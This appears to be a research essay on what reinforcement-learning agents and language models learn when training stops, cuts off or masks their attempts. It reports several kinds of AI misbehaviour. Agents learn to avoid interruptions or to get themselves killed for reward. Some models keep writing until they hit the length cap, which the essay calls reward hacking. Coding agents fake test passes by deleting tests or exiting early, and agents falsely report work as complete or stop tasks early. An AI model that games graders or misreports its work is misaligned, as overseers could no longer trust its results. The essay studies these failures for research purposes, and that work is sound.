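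Pronovost and colleagues explain this with geometry. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. These points fill a many-sided solid. The rate of stops changes linearly across the solid, so the policies with the lowest rate form one of its faces, which can be as small as a single corner.

If the supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, that face shrinks to a point, and avoiding stops amounts to doing the task. If the supervisor objects to only one bad action in one situation, the face is large and contains many useless policies. The researchers define how informative the stops are by the largest difference in true reward between any two policies on the face, with a smaller difference meaning more informative stops. They also prove that no fixed rule for choosing among the policies on a face is best for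 every task, so the agent needs some other source of information about its task.

Their own method, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), gets this information from an earlier policy π₀, usually one made by imitating demonstrations. At each step, the agent tries to maximise

−φ(s,a) − ω × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where φ is the probability of a stop, KL measures how far the new policy π departs from the earlier one, and ω sets the weight of that departure. In Lunar Lander ω was 0.001, yet this slight pull toward the earlier policy was enough to make the craft land. When the researchers supplied an earlier policy that had learned only from the stops themselves, and so added no new information, RIFT left its success rate close to where it started, at nearly 50%.

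The researchers also made the supervisor less reliable. In these tests, the supervisor was a program with access to an expert policy. It stopped the craft when an action was sufficiently worse than the expert's. The table gives the trained agents' success rates when flying without a supervisor.

| How the supervisor behaved in training | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the craft at once | 0.62 | 0.99 |
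| Stopped it 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Stopped it 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Had an 80% chance of a needless stop per flight | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Had a 99% chance of a needless stop per flight | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Missed 80% of the moments that called for a stop | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Missed 99% of them | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The figures for RLIF vary so much between training runs that small differences between rows mean little, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. When a stop comes late, the penalty falls on whatever the craft was doing at the time, which may have nothing to do with the original mistake. A tester who tolerates a model's behaviour for twenty turns and then closes the session creates a similar problem.

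Needless stops are coincidences, since nothing the craft did caused them. RIFT's success rate stayed above 0.9 until more than nine flights in ten ended needlessly. Pronovost and colleagues attribute the later decline to lost data, because the agent doesn't see the rest of a flight that is stopped needlessly. Missed stops did less damage. If the supervisor misses a fraction p of the moments that call for a stop, the average penalty shrinks from −1 to −(1 − p), but the agent still sees what happens next. These results fit the earlier argument that coincidences tend to average out over many attempts, though needless stops also use up attempts.

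Avoiding stops can produce better behaviour than the supervisor had in mind. In one test, the supervisor objected to descent speeds that the expert itself used. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than the expert and, if a first landing failed, to circle round and try again. Neither the expert nor the earlier policy had done this. Under the same supervisor, RLIF again learned to stay off the ground.

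### When the stop itself is the penalty

In all of these runs a stop carried a penalty of −1, so agents predictably learned to avoid stops. In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Pronovost and colleagues set the reward for stops to zero throughout and changed only how the software recorded them, treating each stop as a termination. The agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate at landing collapsed. With nothing to learn from the supervisor, it should have kept flying like the earlier policy it started from.

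This is because a termination counts the rest of the flight as worth zero, whereas a truncation would have used an estimate of its value. With the penalty removed, being stopped was bad for the agent if flying on was worth more than zero, and good if it was worth less.

Although the reward for stops was zero, the agent could still gain by flying on. Its objective included terms for resembling the earlier policy and for keeping its actions varied, and these added up only while the flight lasted. Since the craft learned to prolong its flights, these terms presumably made flying on worth more than zero. If they had been negative on balance, the same software setting would have taught it to get itself stopped. That would match the imitation-learning agents described earlier, which prolonged or shortened their episodes depending on whether a biased reward was positive or negative.

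Pronovost and colleagues found that their training method could be unstable in a running task called Half Cheetah, where performance could collapse at zero reward because of how the software represented the earlier policy's actions. They corrected this in all their reported experiments, and the running agent then stayed close to its earlier policy. The most likely cause of the lander's collapse is therefore the labelling of stops rather than instability. The evidence is still a handful of training curves from one game, and the size of the effect would depend on the reward scale and on how often the supervisor steps in.

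An agent can learn from being stopped even if nobody rewards or punishes the stop. This is the most useful result here for anyone worried about agents learning things nobody meant to teach them.

### Dying to repeat the easy part

The agents so far either ignored stops or avoided them, but an agent in the Atari game Road Runner learned to cause one. The player runs from a coyote, collects birdseed for points and loses a life when the coyote catches up. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known trick in which the agent lets itself die at a precise moment near the end of level 1. The game then sends it back to repeat part of that level, where it earns more points than it would on level 2, which takes a long time to master. A human player would not get stuck this way, because people can see that practicing level 2 will be worthwhile.

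The agent loses a life when it dies, but the game continues, so it gains from what happens next, and avoiding level 2 is only part of that gain. The closest parallel for a language model is a tester who responds to a protest by switching to an easier task. If the model scores better on the easier task, and training credits the protest with that score, the model is rewarded for protesting.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play and blocked any move that would let the coyote catch it on level 1. The agent received a penalty for each blocked move. The researchers then trained a second network to imitate the person's decisions and take over. There were few deaths at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way to die, by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting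 there for the coyote. The second network had apparently never learned to recognise danger in that position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

Correcting mistakes in the watching network's training examples took 20 minutes and cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, but didn't eliminate deaths. As long as dying increased its reward, the agent kept trying random actions, some of which could get past the watching network. Blocking one route to a rewarded ending doesn't remove the reward, so an agent that keeps training may find another route.

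Penalizing an agent does not reliably stop it either, because it can forget the penalty. In the game Pong, the researchers gave the agent a large negative reward for entering a forbidden area at the bottom of the screen, but did not block it. The agent learned to stay away most of the time but never stopped going back. In a version with blocking, the probability of a forbidden move kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3, long after the agent had mastered the game. When the researchers froze the agent's learning and removed the randomness from its choices, it made no forbidden moves. They concluded that an agent which rarely enters the forbidden area is rarely penalized, so further training gradually overwrites what it learned about the penalty.

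### From landers to language models

The value assigned to an ending should affect language models too, because the effect comes from how training scores endings, not from anything specific to spacecraft. Most language-model training has no learned value estimate, so the equivalent mistake is to score a stopped attempt without considering how it would probably have turned out.

Q-learning's indifference to interruptions does not easily carry over to language models, which mostly learn by policy gradients. A2C, which also learns this way, pressed the button. Leike and colleagues say that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, although a simple change can sometimes make them so. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods could be fixed. They also warned that removing interrupted episodes from the data is likely to introduce bias, as happened when Cursor's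 coding model learned to produce broken tool calls.

Hidden time limits affect language models less severely. Most language-model training uses complete returns, and Pardo and colleagues point out that methods of this kind avoid one of the errors in their grid game, where the agent's value estimates counted goals it had no time to reach. These methods still cannot learn to act at the last moment without some sense of time. But a language model can see its own transcript, so it can roughly tell how much of its allowance it has used. That is enough to learn when the end is near if the limit is always the same, but if the limit varies and the model isn't told what it is, the model is in much the same position as the agent in Last Moment.

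Language models also start with knowledge that these agents lacked. The lander trained for 2.5 million steps, and the Road Runner agent found its second way of dying only after 16 million frames, largely by chance. A language model has already read many texts in which people complain about a task and are excused from it. It would not need to discover protest through random actions, so training might reinforce protest after fewer attempts. But a language model usually gets far fewer attempts at any one task than these agents had.

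These experiments differ most from real test runs in their supervisors. The lander's supervisor was a fixed rule about the craft's position, speed or choice of action, and the off-switch tile interrupted the agent at random, with a 50% chance. The researchers themselves watched the Atari agents, but they were looking for particular moves on a screen, and an agent could not make them feel sorry for it. Only the imagined driver Adam changes his mind because of how another agent behaves toward him. A tester who reads a distressed message might stop the run for many reasons, including sympathy that depends on how the message is worded. No experiment with a simulated agent has tested whether an agent can learn from that kind of sympathy during training.

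## What do language models learn when training cuts them off?

Training often cuts language models off, usually because they reach a length cap that they can't extend by asking. Developers set the cap because generating attempts is often the slowest part of training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that it takes roughly 70% to more than 90% of the time in each training step. If the trainer waits for every attempt to finish, a few very long answers can hold up the whole batch.

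A model trained on mathematics reasons at length before giving its final answer, so if it hits the cap first, there is usually no answer to grade. The developer still has to decide how to score the attempt, whether the model was a few lines from the solution or had been repeating itself for thousands of tokens.

Only long answers hit a length cap, so a model can learn a real connection between how much it writes and whether it gets cut off. Depending on how the developer treats unfinished answers, the model may learn to write less, or to keep writing until it hits the cap so that its answer isn't graded.

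### Three ways to treat an unfinished answer

The simplest way to handle an unfinished answer is to score it as wrong. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and within a length limit, and 0 otherwise. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) shows that this rule is a special case of rewarding short answers. A developer who adds a cap only to save money, and gives 0 to any answer that hits it, is therefore also training the model to be brief.

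Another treatment is masking, which leaves unfinished answers out of the training update. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, supports masking because scoring an unfinished answer as wrong can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which adds noise to training.

*DAPO* also introduces a penalty that grows gradually as an answer nears the cap. If |y| is the length of the answer in tokens, L_max is the cap and L_cache is the width of a zone just below it, the penalty is:

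- 0 if |y| ≤ L_max − L_cache
- (L_max − L_cache − |y|) / L_cache if L_max − L_cache < |y| ≤ L_max
- −1 if |y| > L_max

The researchers capped answers at 20,480 tokens and applied the penalty over the last 4,096, so it starts at 16,384 tokens. They added it to a correctness score of +1 or −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone, so it loses half a point and scores 0.5. An answer that reaches the cap without a result scores −2, compared with −1 for a short wrong answer. The gradual penalty lets the model learn from small differences in length before it reaches the cap, whereas a plain cutoff treats an answer one token under the limit like a short one.

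### When unfinished answers don't count

The most useful comparison of scoring and masking comes from He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of reasoning. In the first stage of training, they capped its answers at 8,000 tokens. A correct answer scored 1, and anything else, including an unfinished answer, scored 0. At the start of training, about 40% of answers hit the cap.

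The model's overall accuracy in training rose steadily, but its accuracy on the answers it finished fell sharply over the first 100 steps and then recovered only slightly. The early improvement came mainly from finishing more answers. He and colleagues explain this by splitting the expected score on a problem in two:

expected score = chance of finishing × accuracy when finished.

The split works because unfinished answers always score 0. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for an overall score of 30%. If it learns to finish 90% but gets only 40% of those right, its score rises to 36%. The model can therefore improve its score while its finished answers get worse on average. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the model finishing answers that used to hit the cap, since those were probably for harder problems.

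To encourage the model to improve its reasoning instead of just shortening it, the researchers tried two kinds of masking, both of which gave unfinished answers an advantage of zero. One still counted those answers as zeros in the group mean, and the other left them out.

To see how much this difference matters, suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, of which two are right, two are wrong and four hit the cap. The table shows the advantages under each treatment, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The last column is the average advantage of the finished answers minus that of the unfinished ones.

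| Treatment of unfinished answers | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Average gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Counted in the mean, then masked | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Left out altogether | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |

When unfinished answers are left out altogether, finishing is no better on average than hitting the cap. Finishing is still worthwhile when the model is likely to be right. But a wrong answer loses half a point and an unfinished one loses nothing, so if an attempt is going badly, the model does better to keep writing until it hits the cap.

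The experiment's results fit this arithmetic. When unfinished answers scored 0, fewer answers hit the cap and overall accuracy rose. When unfinished answers were left out altogether, accuracy on finished answers rose, but more and more answers hit the cap and overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues call this "a form of reward hacking", meaning the model improved its score in a way its designers did not intend. The version that counted unfinished answers in the mean gave results in between.

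Neither kind of masking made the model better at mathematics with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which answers rarely reach. All three models were equally accurate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The researchers suggest that excluding so many answers may have left too little data to learn from. They used no masking in their final recipe.

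This experiment is the closest controlled evidence from language-model training on what happens when developers drop attempts that end in a particular way. As with the broken tool calls from Cursor's Composer, dropping an ending from training made it more common. If developers dropped every attempt that ended in protest, the last row of the table would apply to protests too. An important difference is that this model already hit the cap on two answers in five, so it had many chances to learn, whereas protests may be rare and end a run only if someone stops it. Answers may also have grown longer partly because nothing discouraged length, and the experiment doesn't separate this from a tendency to keep writing when an attempt is failing.

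### Learning to be brief

Scoring unfinished answers as wrong made the answers of the model from He and colleagues much shorter. After the first stage of training, it used an average of about 5,400 tokens on AIME problems, down from about 12,500, with similar accuracy. This test allowed 32,000 tokens, so the model had learned a habit of writing shorter answers that persisted after the training cap was gone.

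Something similar may happen when developers aren't trying to shorten answers. *PAEC* (2026) capped answers at 3,072 tokens to save computing power. About a tenth of answers hit the cap at first, and this share fell as the model adapted. *PAEC* acknowledges that the cap may have selected against long answers. In *JustRL* (2025), average length fell from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 under a cap of 16,000, without any explicit penalty for length. The cap is a weaker explanation there because the average answer started well below it, and the model may have learned to leave out unnecessary steps.

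A model can also shorten its answers more than the cap requires. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a cap to teach a reasoning model to be concise. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model at first scored zero on all 16 attempts at nearly half of the problems, mostly because every attempt was too long. Those problems produced no update, so the model could learn only from problems it could already solve briefly.

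Later in training, the model had the opposite problem: it got all 16 attempts right on nearly 40% of problems, most of them easy. In a run that kept both kinds of problem, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap. When Liu and colleagues replaced problems whose attempts all got the same score, answers first got shorter, then grew to use most of the limit. With this and other changes to training, their method cut average length by more than 70% without losing accuracy.

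Evidence conflicts on whether a model can unlearn this brevity. He and colleagues trained one model with a cap of 16,000 tokens throughout and another with a cap of 8,000 that they raised to 16,000 at step 540. The second model's answers then immediately began to get longer and more accurate. Within about 500 steps, it had caught up with the first at around 60% on AIME, and starting with the lower cap had saved about 100 hours of training.

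*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for models trained to write code. Tight caps early in training left models writing shorter, less varied answers even after the cap was raised. The effect was stronger with tighter caps and longer training, and past a certain point the models barely recovered. The results may differ because the model in the Skywork experiment had already learned to reason for more than 12,000 tokens and could return to doing so, while the coding models were still learning to write longer answers when the cap was applied.

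### When masking helps

Masking unfinished answers helped in *DAPO*, which started from Qwen2.5-32B, a model without the long-reasoning training that the Skywork model had. Basic GRPO brought it to 30% on AIME 2024. Masking raised this to 36%, and changing how training clips its updates raised it to 38%. Adding the gradual length penalty brought it to 41%, and the complete recipe reached 50%. The researchers added these changes one after another, so the figures don't show how much each would help alone.

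The length of the cap explains some of the disagreement, because it affects which answers are left unfinished. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for Qwen3-8B models, found that masking helped substantially with a cap of 8,000 tokens but much less with a cap of 20,000. At 20,000, many of the unfinished answers were repetitive or showed no sign of ending, so scoring them as wrong was reasonable and masking them had little benefit. At 8,000, more of the unfinished answers contained sensible reasoning that the cap had cut short. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small reasoning model, where most answers longer than 32,000 tokens were also longer than 64,000.

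In the run with instruction-tuned models, masking also affected how well the model learned to end its answers. Without masking, a growing share of unfinished answers were stuck in repetition, while with masking that share stayed low. *Part I* attributes the growth to the model getting worse at predicting when to produce the end-of-sequence token. The model was losing the ability to stop, which is different from learning that short answers are rewarded.

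Whether masking helps also depends on how many answers hit the cap. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) turned on a widely recommended masking setting and found that learning stalled. Most of the model's attempts were long for good reasons and regularly hit the cap, so the setting removed most of the training data. The few attempts left in each group tended to get the same score, which left the model with nothing to learn from. The training loss did not reveal the cause. Verma recommends masking only when unfinished answers are unusual, and otherwise raising the cap so that good attempts can finish. Verma gives no figures for the share of attempts lost, but He and colleagues suspected the same mechanism in their own results.

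Frequent cut-offs also accompanied unstable training in larger experiments. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), runs with 768 attempts per update usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of attempts hit the cap, and performance did not recover unless the researchers intervened. With the more stable recipe, fewer than 5% of an 8-billion-parameter model's attempts hit the cap for over 90% of training. With 2,048 attempts per update, the share occasionally approached 7% without causing trouble, because enough finished attempts remained. The researchers treat a high share as a warning sign. It may be partly a result of instability, since a model that is already going wrong may ramble.

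That recipe avoids many unfinished answers by interrupting the model's reasoning before it reaches the cap. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the software inserts a message beginning "Okay, time is up", and the model then has to give its final answer. This gives the grader an answer to score, so the developer doesn't have to guess what the attempt was worth. Varying the interruption point also helps the model cope with different lengths. Replacing the interruptions with a length penalty did not improve performance.

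These findings suggest that masking works best when unfinished answers are rare and hitting the cap is poor evidence that an attempt was failing, but they don't fully settle the disagreement. At a cap of 8,000 tokens, masking improved performance and shortened answers in *Part I*, while in the Skywork experiment it slowed the shortening and, in one version, made more answers hit the cap. The most likely reason for the difference is the starting model, since the Skywork experiment began with one whose answers were already far too long for the cap.

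By this reasoning, runs that a tester stops because of a protest would be poor candidates for masking even if they were rare, because most of them would probably already be failing.

Li and colleagues tried a compromise that masks only some unfinished answers. An answer qualifies for masking if it reaches the maximum length, is not already incorrect, and ends with 128 tokens that differ from the 128 before them. The last condition rules out some answers stuck in repetition. They then mask a random share of the qualifying answers and train on the rest as usual.

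Masking a larger share made the model's answers grow longer faster and accuracy improve sooner, but it also made the answers less varied and lowered peak accuracy. Masking 30% of qualifying answers made length grow about as fast as masking all unfinished answers. With full masking, accuracy rose quickly and then fell steeply, while conditional masking was more stable and ended with higher accuracy than either full masking or none. The experiments used small models on coding problems, so the best share may differ in other settings. They do show that a developer can reduce the penalty for long answers without masking every unfinished one.

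### Agents that run out of time

Coding agents raise a different problem, because an unfinished attempt can still earn the full reward. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), made with the research group Agentica, is an agent trained from Qwen3-32B to fix faults in real software. It edits files over many steps and calls a "finish" tool to signal that the work is done. The reward is 1 if the code passes the selected tests and 0 otherwise. A run also ends if the agent fills its context window, reaches the step limit or takes more than 20 minutes.

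Code can pass its tests even if the agent never calls the finish tool. An agent might fix the fault in its first ten steps, not realise it, and spend the rest of the run changing unrelated files. If training rewards the whole attempt, it also encourages the aimless changes at the end. Together AI therefore masks every run that ends at one of these limits, so that the agent earns a reward only when it deliberately submits its work. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, this prevented or delayed a collapse in reward during training.

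Scoring unfinished attempts can deny credit to good reasoning, which is the main objection in mathematics, or reward poor work by accident, which is the concern with DeepSWE. Masking those attempts addresses both problems, but it also lets an agent that expects to fail avoid a bad score by using up its time.

It is unclear whether DeepSWE learned to do this. With masking, it came to write less at each step but take more steps on average. Together AI considers this an improvement because the agent was spreading its reasoning over the task instead of overthinking individual steps. That is plausible, but agents that learned to keep going on hopeless tasks until they hit a limit would also take more steps. One could tell by checking whether more runs on hard tasks reached a limit as training went on, as He and colleagues did for mathematics.

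### Stopping failing attempts early

Developers sometimes stop attempts well before the cap to avoid spending compute on text that is unlikely to be useful. These stops are more like a tester's decision than a fixed limit is, because they depend on how the attempt is going. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how stopping early affects learning.

Their method adds a stopping rule to PPO, a standard training method that, unlike GRPO, learns a value estimate. At each token, the software calculates

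g = log-probability of the most likely token − log-probability of the token chosen.

This is zero when the model writes its most likely next token and grows when it writes something less likely. The software adjusts g for its usual size and keeps a running average, z. It stops the attempt when

z > β × max(V, ε),

where V is the estimated reward still to come, ε is a small minimum and β controls how strict the rule is. An attempt with good prospects can therefore contain more unlikely choices before it is stopped. The software adjusts β to stop about a quarter of attempts, and it doesn't apply the rule until the value estimate has had time to become useful.

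A stopped attempt gets a reward of −1, and the software treats the stop as a termination. The penalty applies at the point where the attempt seems to have gone wrong, and training passes it back to the earlier steps.

On the 7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues also used, the method generated 22% fewer tokens than ordinary PPO over the course of training. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 71.2% to 73.2%. Further runs tested what made the difference, using AIME 2024:

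| Training method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, no early stops | 45.3% |
| Early stops with the penalty | 46.3% |
| Early stops without the penalty | 43.7% |
| Random stops at the same rate | 42.4% |

Stopping attempts without a penalty was worse than not stopping them, and the model wrote longer attempts than it did with the penalty. This fits the idea that a model's response to a stop depends on the value assigned to that stop. Random stops did worst, even though they saved nearly as many tokens. They ignored whether an attempt was failing, so they interrupted good work too. The differences are only a few points on a small test, but the comparison shows that the gain over random stops came from choosing which attempts to stop.

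The rule still stops some attempts that would have succeeded. Li and colleagues counted these by letting attempts continue past the point where the rule would have stopped them and excluding the extra text from training. They report a rate of 2.7% but define it both as a share of all attempts and as a share of correct ones. If it is a share of all attempts, and the rule stops a quarter of them, about one in nine stopped attempts would have succeeded.

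Gholipour and colleagues note that, among the methods they reviewed for stopping attempts early, only this one measures how often it stops a successful attempt. They add that training on shortened attempts can correctly optimise a model for a task whose rules include those stops, but that treating every stop as a failure makes sense only if the stopped attempts really were failing. The 2.7% directly measures how often that assumption is wrong.

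Some methods avoid the assumption by pausing an attempt instead of ending it. Gholipour and colleagues describe how the training process for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, saves unfinished attempts and continues them in a later step. The attempt can then receive its real score. However, different parts of it come from different versions of the model, and the trainer may have to leave the older parts out of the update.

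ESPO's rule could also unintentionally discourage particular kinds of writing. An expression of distress in the middle of a proof would probably contain unlikely words and appear when the estimated reward was low, both of which make a stop and its penalty more likely. If so, training would tend to suppress the distress along with the failed reasoning. This prediction from the formula is untested. However, Li and colleagues found that their method kept the model's word choices more varied than ordinary PPO did, so the rule doesn't simply push the model toward its most predictable text.

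Early stopping is harder to apply to agents. In mathematics, an early mistake often ruins everything after it, but an agent can recover from a mistake, and its reward may depend on something it does near the end. Gholipour and colleagues point to a related method that trains on only the beginnings of attempts and fails on tasks where the ending matters. If the software stops an agent when it complains after ten failed commands, training won't include the recovery it might have made on the eleventh.

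## Do models learn to end tasks themselves?

A length cap can stop a run, but an agent can also end the run itself. It can call its submit tool after ten minutes, even with hours left, and training then scores whatever it submitted. An agent could therefore learn when stopping leads to a higher score.

Some agents stop at odd moments. They trick a grader into recording a pass, rush as if they were about to run out of space, or hand in unfinished work with a list of what is missing. They may have learned this from how training scored endings, but it's also possible that a developer trained the habit deliberately, that the model picked it up from human writing, or that the task was too hard.

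### Endings that fool the grader

The case that models learn to end tasks themselves is strongest in coding tasks where the model's own program can cut the test short. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), developers usually build training tasks from public software. They take a bug that someone has already fixed, restore the code from before the fix, and ask the agent to repair it. Hidden tests on the agent's version then determine the reward. Known ways to cheat include deleting the tests and exiting early with a status that signals success, so that the grader records a pass even though the code has not passed the tests.

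Training reinforces this kind of false finish just as it would a real solution. Suppose a model attempts a task it can't solve eight times, and each pass scores +1 and each failure −1. If seven attempts fail and one ends in a false pass, the group mean is −0.75 and the false pass gets an advantage of +1.75. If the eighth attempt were instead a protest scored 0, its advantage would be +0.875, half as much. When success scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the false pass is still reinforced but the protest is not.

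*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether training a model's character beforehand would prevent cheating. The researchers started with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and versions of it that had already had character training. They trained these models on coding tasks with exploitable graders, then measured cheating on separate tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution could not pass. Character training did not prevent the cheating. The measure includes other kinds of cheating besides ending a task early, so it doesn't show how often the models did that. The original model also cheated often on one set of simpler tasks before the coding training, so that training can't be the only cause of the cheating.

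Researchers also worry that a model that learns to cheat at coding will misbehave in unrelated situations, a problem they call emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents did not protect against it.

A reward for false finishes explains why the trick would become more common during training. Other explanations are weaker because they don't account for that increase. Human writing about the trick might explain why a model first tries it, and inability explains why the model can't pass honestly.

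Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a milder form of the same problem. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found cases where the model chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch.

Anthropic also looked for internal signs that the model was taking its grader into account. In coding tasks with exploitable graders, these signs became more common as training went on. When researchers suppressed them, the model said less often that it had followed the user's instructions, and its reward fell. The experiments used a somewhat different version of the model than the released one, and suppression mostly changed how the model presented its work. Still, the results suggest that training can teach a model to sound as though it has done what the user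 asked.

Developers can remove much of the incentive for false finishes by checking that the tests ran. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks in which a step earns zero if the build fails, fewer tests run than expected, or grading takes too long. A model that cuts the tests short therefore scores no better than one that gives a wrong answer. These checks are easy to get wrong. When the researchers attacked early versions of their own graders, several graders passed work that hadn't been done.

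### Hurrying to finish near a limit

Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, reported that the model raised Devin's scores on end-to-end tests by 12%. But it managed its own work so differently from earlier models that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design.

Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that as Sonnet 4.5 approached the limit of its context window, it began summarising its work and making quicker decisions. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room. Its estimates of how many tokens remained were very precise but consistently too low. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name doesn't establish that the model feels anything.

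Cognition solved the problem by turning on a mode with a context window of 1 million tokens while still capping use at 200,000. This changed how much room the model appeared to have, and it then worked normally. If the model had rushed because it worked badly with that much text, it should have kept rushing under the same cap, so the result is good evidence against that explanation.

Training could have produced this habit if attempts that overran the context window counted as failures. Wrapping up early would then be safer than running out. Underestimating the remaining space would also make sense, since stopping slightly early usually does less harm than losing the whole attempt. Length caps similarly taught one model to write shorter answers even when it later had more room. But no known experiment compares versions of Sonnet 4.5 whose training treated overruns differently.

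Anthropic may also have trained the model to keep track of its context. Alongside Sonnet 4.5, it released a tool that clears old results from the context as it fills up and another that lets the model store memories outside the context. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, guessed from the model's behaviour that Anthropic had trained it on the working habits of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If so, Anthropic intended the model to be aware of the limit, and the rushing was a side effect. Both explanations could be true, because a model that has learned to track its remaining space can also learn from what happens when that space runs out.

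Anthropic's engineers ran into the habit in long coding sessions, according to an Anthropic engineering post. They tried compaction, in which the same agent carries on from a summary, but this was not enough with Sonnet 4.5. They had to clear the context completely and start a fresh agent with notes on the work so far.

Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped rushing on its own, so the engineers dropped these resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, describing the behaviour as gone and the resets as "dead weight". The change shows that a limited context does not make rushing unavoidable. Its cause is unclear because the new model differs from the old one in many ways.

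The problem came up again in 2026, when people trying out early versions of Mythos 5 complained of laziness and context anxiety, including cases where the model stopped complex tasks early for unclear reasons. Anthropic cautions that not all of this feedback matched its own measurements.

Anthropic investigated some of these early stops with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one case, a user asked Mythos 5 to search a knowledge base exhaustively. The model made one tool call, said there were no relevant papers and stopped. The descriptions referred to an exhausted token budget, although a counter in the conversation showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. In another case, the model was winding down a very long code-optimisation session, and the descriptions included "I'm tired, risk of errors increases". The model's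 visible text gave neither reason.

Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be wrong. Even an accurate one shows only that the model associated its situation with an idea, and that idea may not have caused the stop. If the budget was the reason, the model seems to have applied a lesson about limits where it didn't fit, because one tool call had used almost none of the budget.

The apparent tiredness is easier to explain as imitation, because people often write about stopping work when they are tired. It may also reflect a real difficulty, since Anthropic's engineers have seen models lose coherence on long tasks as their context fills. A model could learn from experience that it is more likely to make errors late in a session, and represent this in the terms people use for fatigue.

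### Stopping with time to spare

Most early stops don't seem to involve concern about a limit. Zeng and colleagues tested nine recent models on tasks of 5 to 15 steps, allowing two to four hours per step. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. They also classified a sample of 2,157 final reports to see how agents explained stopping.

| How the agent ended a failed step | Share of failed steps |
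|---|---|
| Reported it complete and named no problem | 52% |
| Named failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway | 26% |
| Gave the time limit as a reason | 3% |
| Left no final report | 19% |

Most false reports of completion look like poor judgement. For the same model and step, failed sessions lasted about as long as successful ones, which suggests that agents stopped when the work seemed finished, whether or not it was. They typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a web-page layout engine that passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only two public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

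Agents also dismissed evidence of mistakes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned an invalid number where the documentation called for zero. The model accepted this because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. When agents reported completing a step without naming a problem, the step failed 57% of the time, not much less than the 65% failure rate for all steps.

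Misjudgement doesn't explain well why the agents that listed what was wrong stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. They may not have known how to fix the problems. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, supports this explanation. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still open, while 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. In nearly all of those 744 runs, the agent had done some work. The researchers conclude that agents failed mainly because they did not find out how to reach a solution.

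Inability still doesn't explain why a stuck agent stops instead of trying something else, but training could. As with protest, if every failure scores 0, even a slight penalty for length would favour stopping. Graders might also reward an honest list of problems more than a false claim of success. In Multi-step SWE, the two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, compared with at most 37% for the other models. Such reports are better for users than false ones, but they don't show why the agent stopped.

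How often agents stop early also depends on how much time they have. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave most of its 17 models about 90 minutes per task. Of the unresolved runs, 79% ran out of time while the agent was still working, and only 19% ended because the agent stopped. The average run lasted 89 minutes, so many agents may have hit the limit before they had any reason to stop, though the tasks and models also differed from those in Multi-step SWE.

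In 14 of the 124 early stops in that benchmark, the agent had earned at least three quarters of the available credit and apparently thought it had finished. By contrast, when Kimi K2.6 stopped early, it had earned an average of only 11%. If training used pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that narrowly misjudged its work would get the same reward as one that abandoned it.

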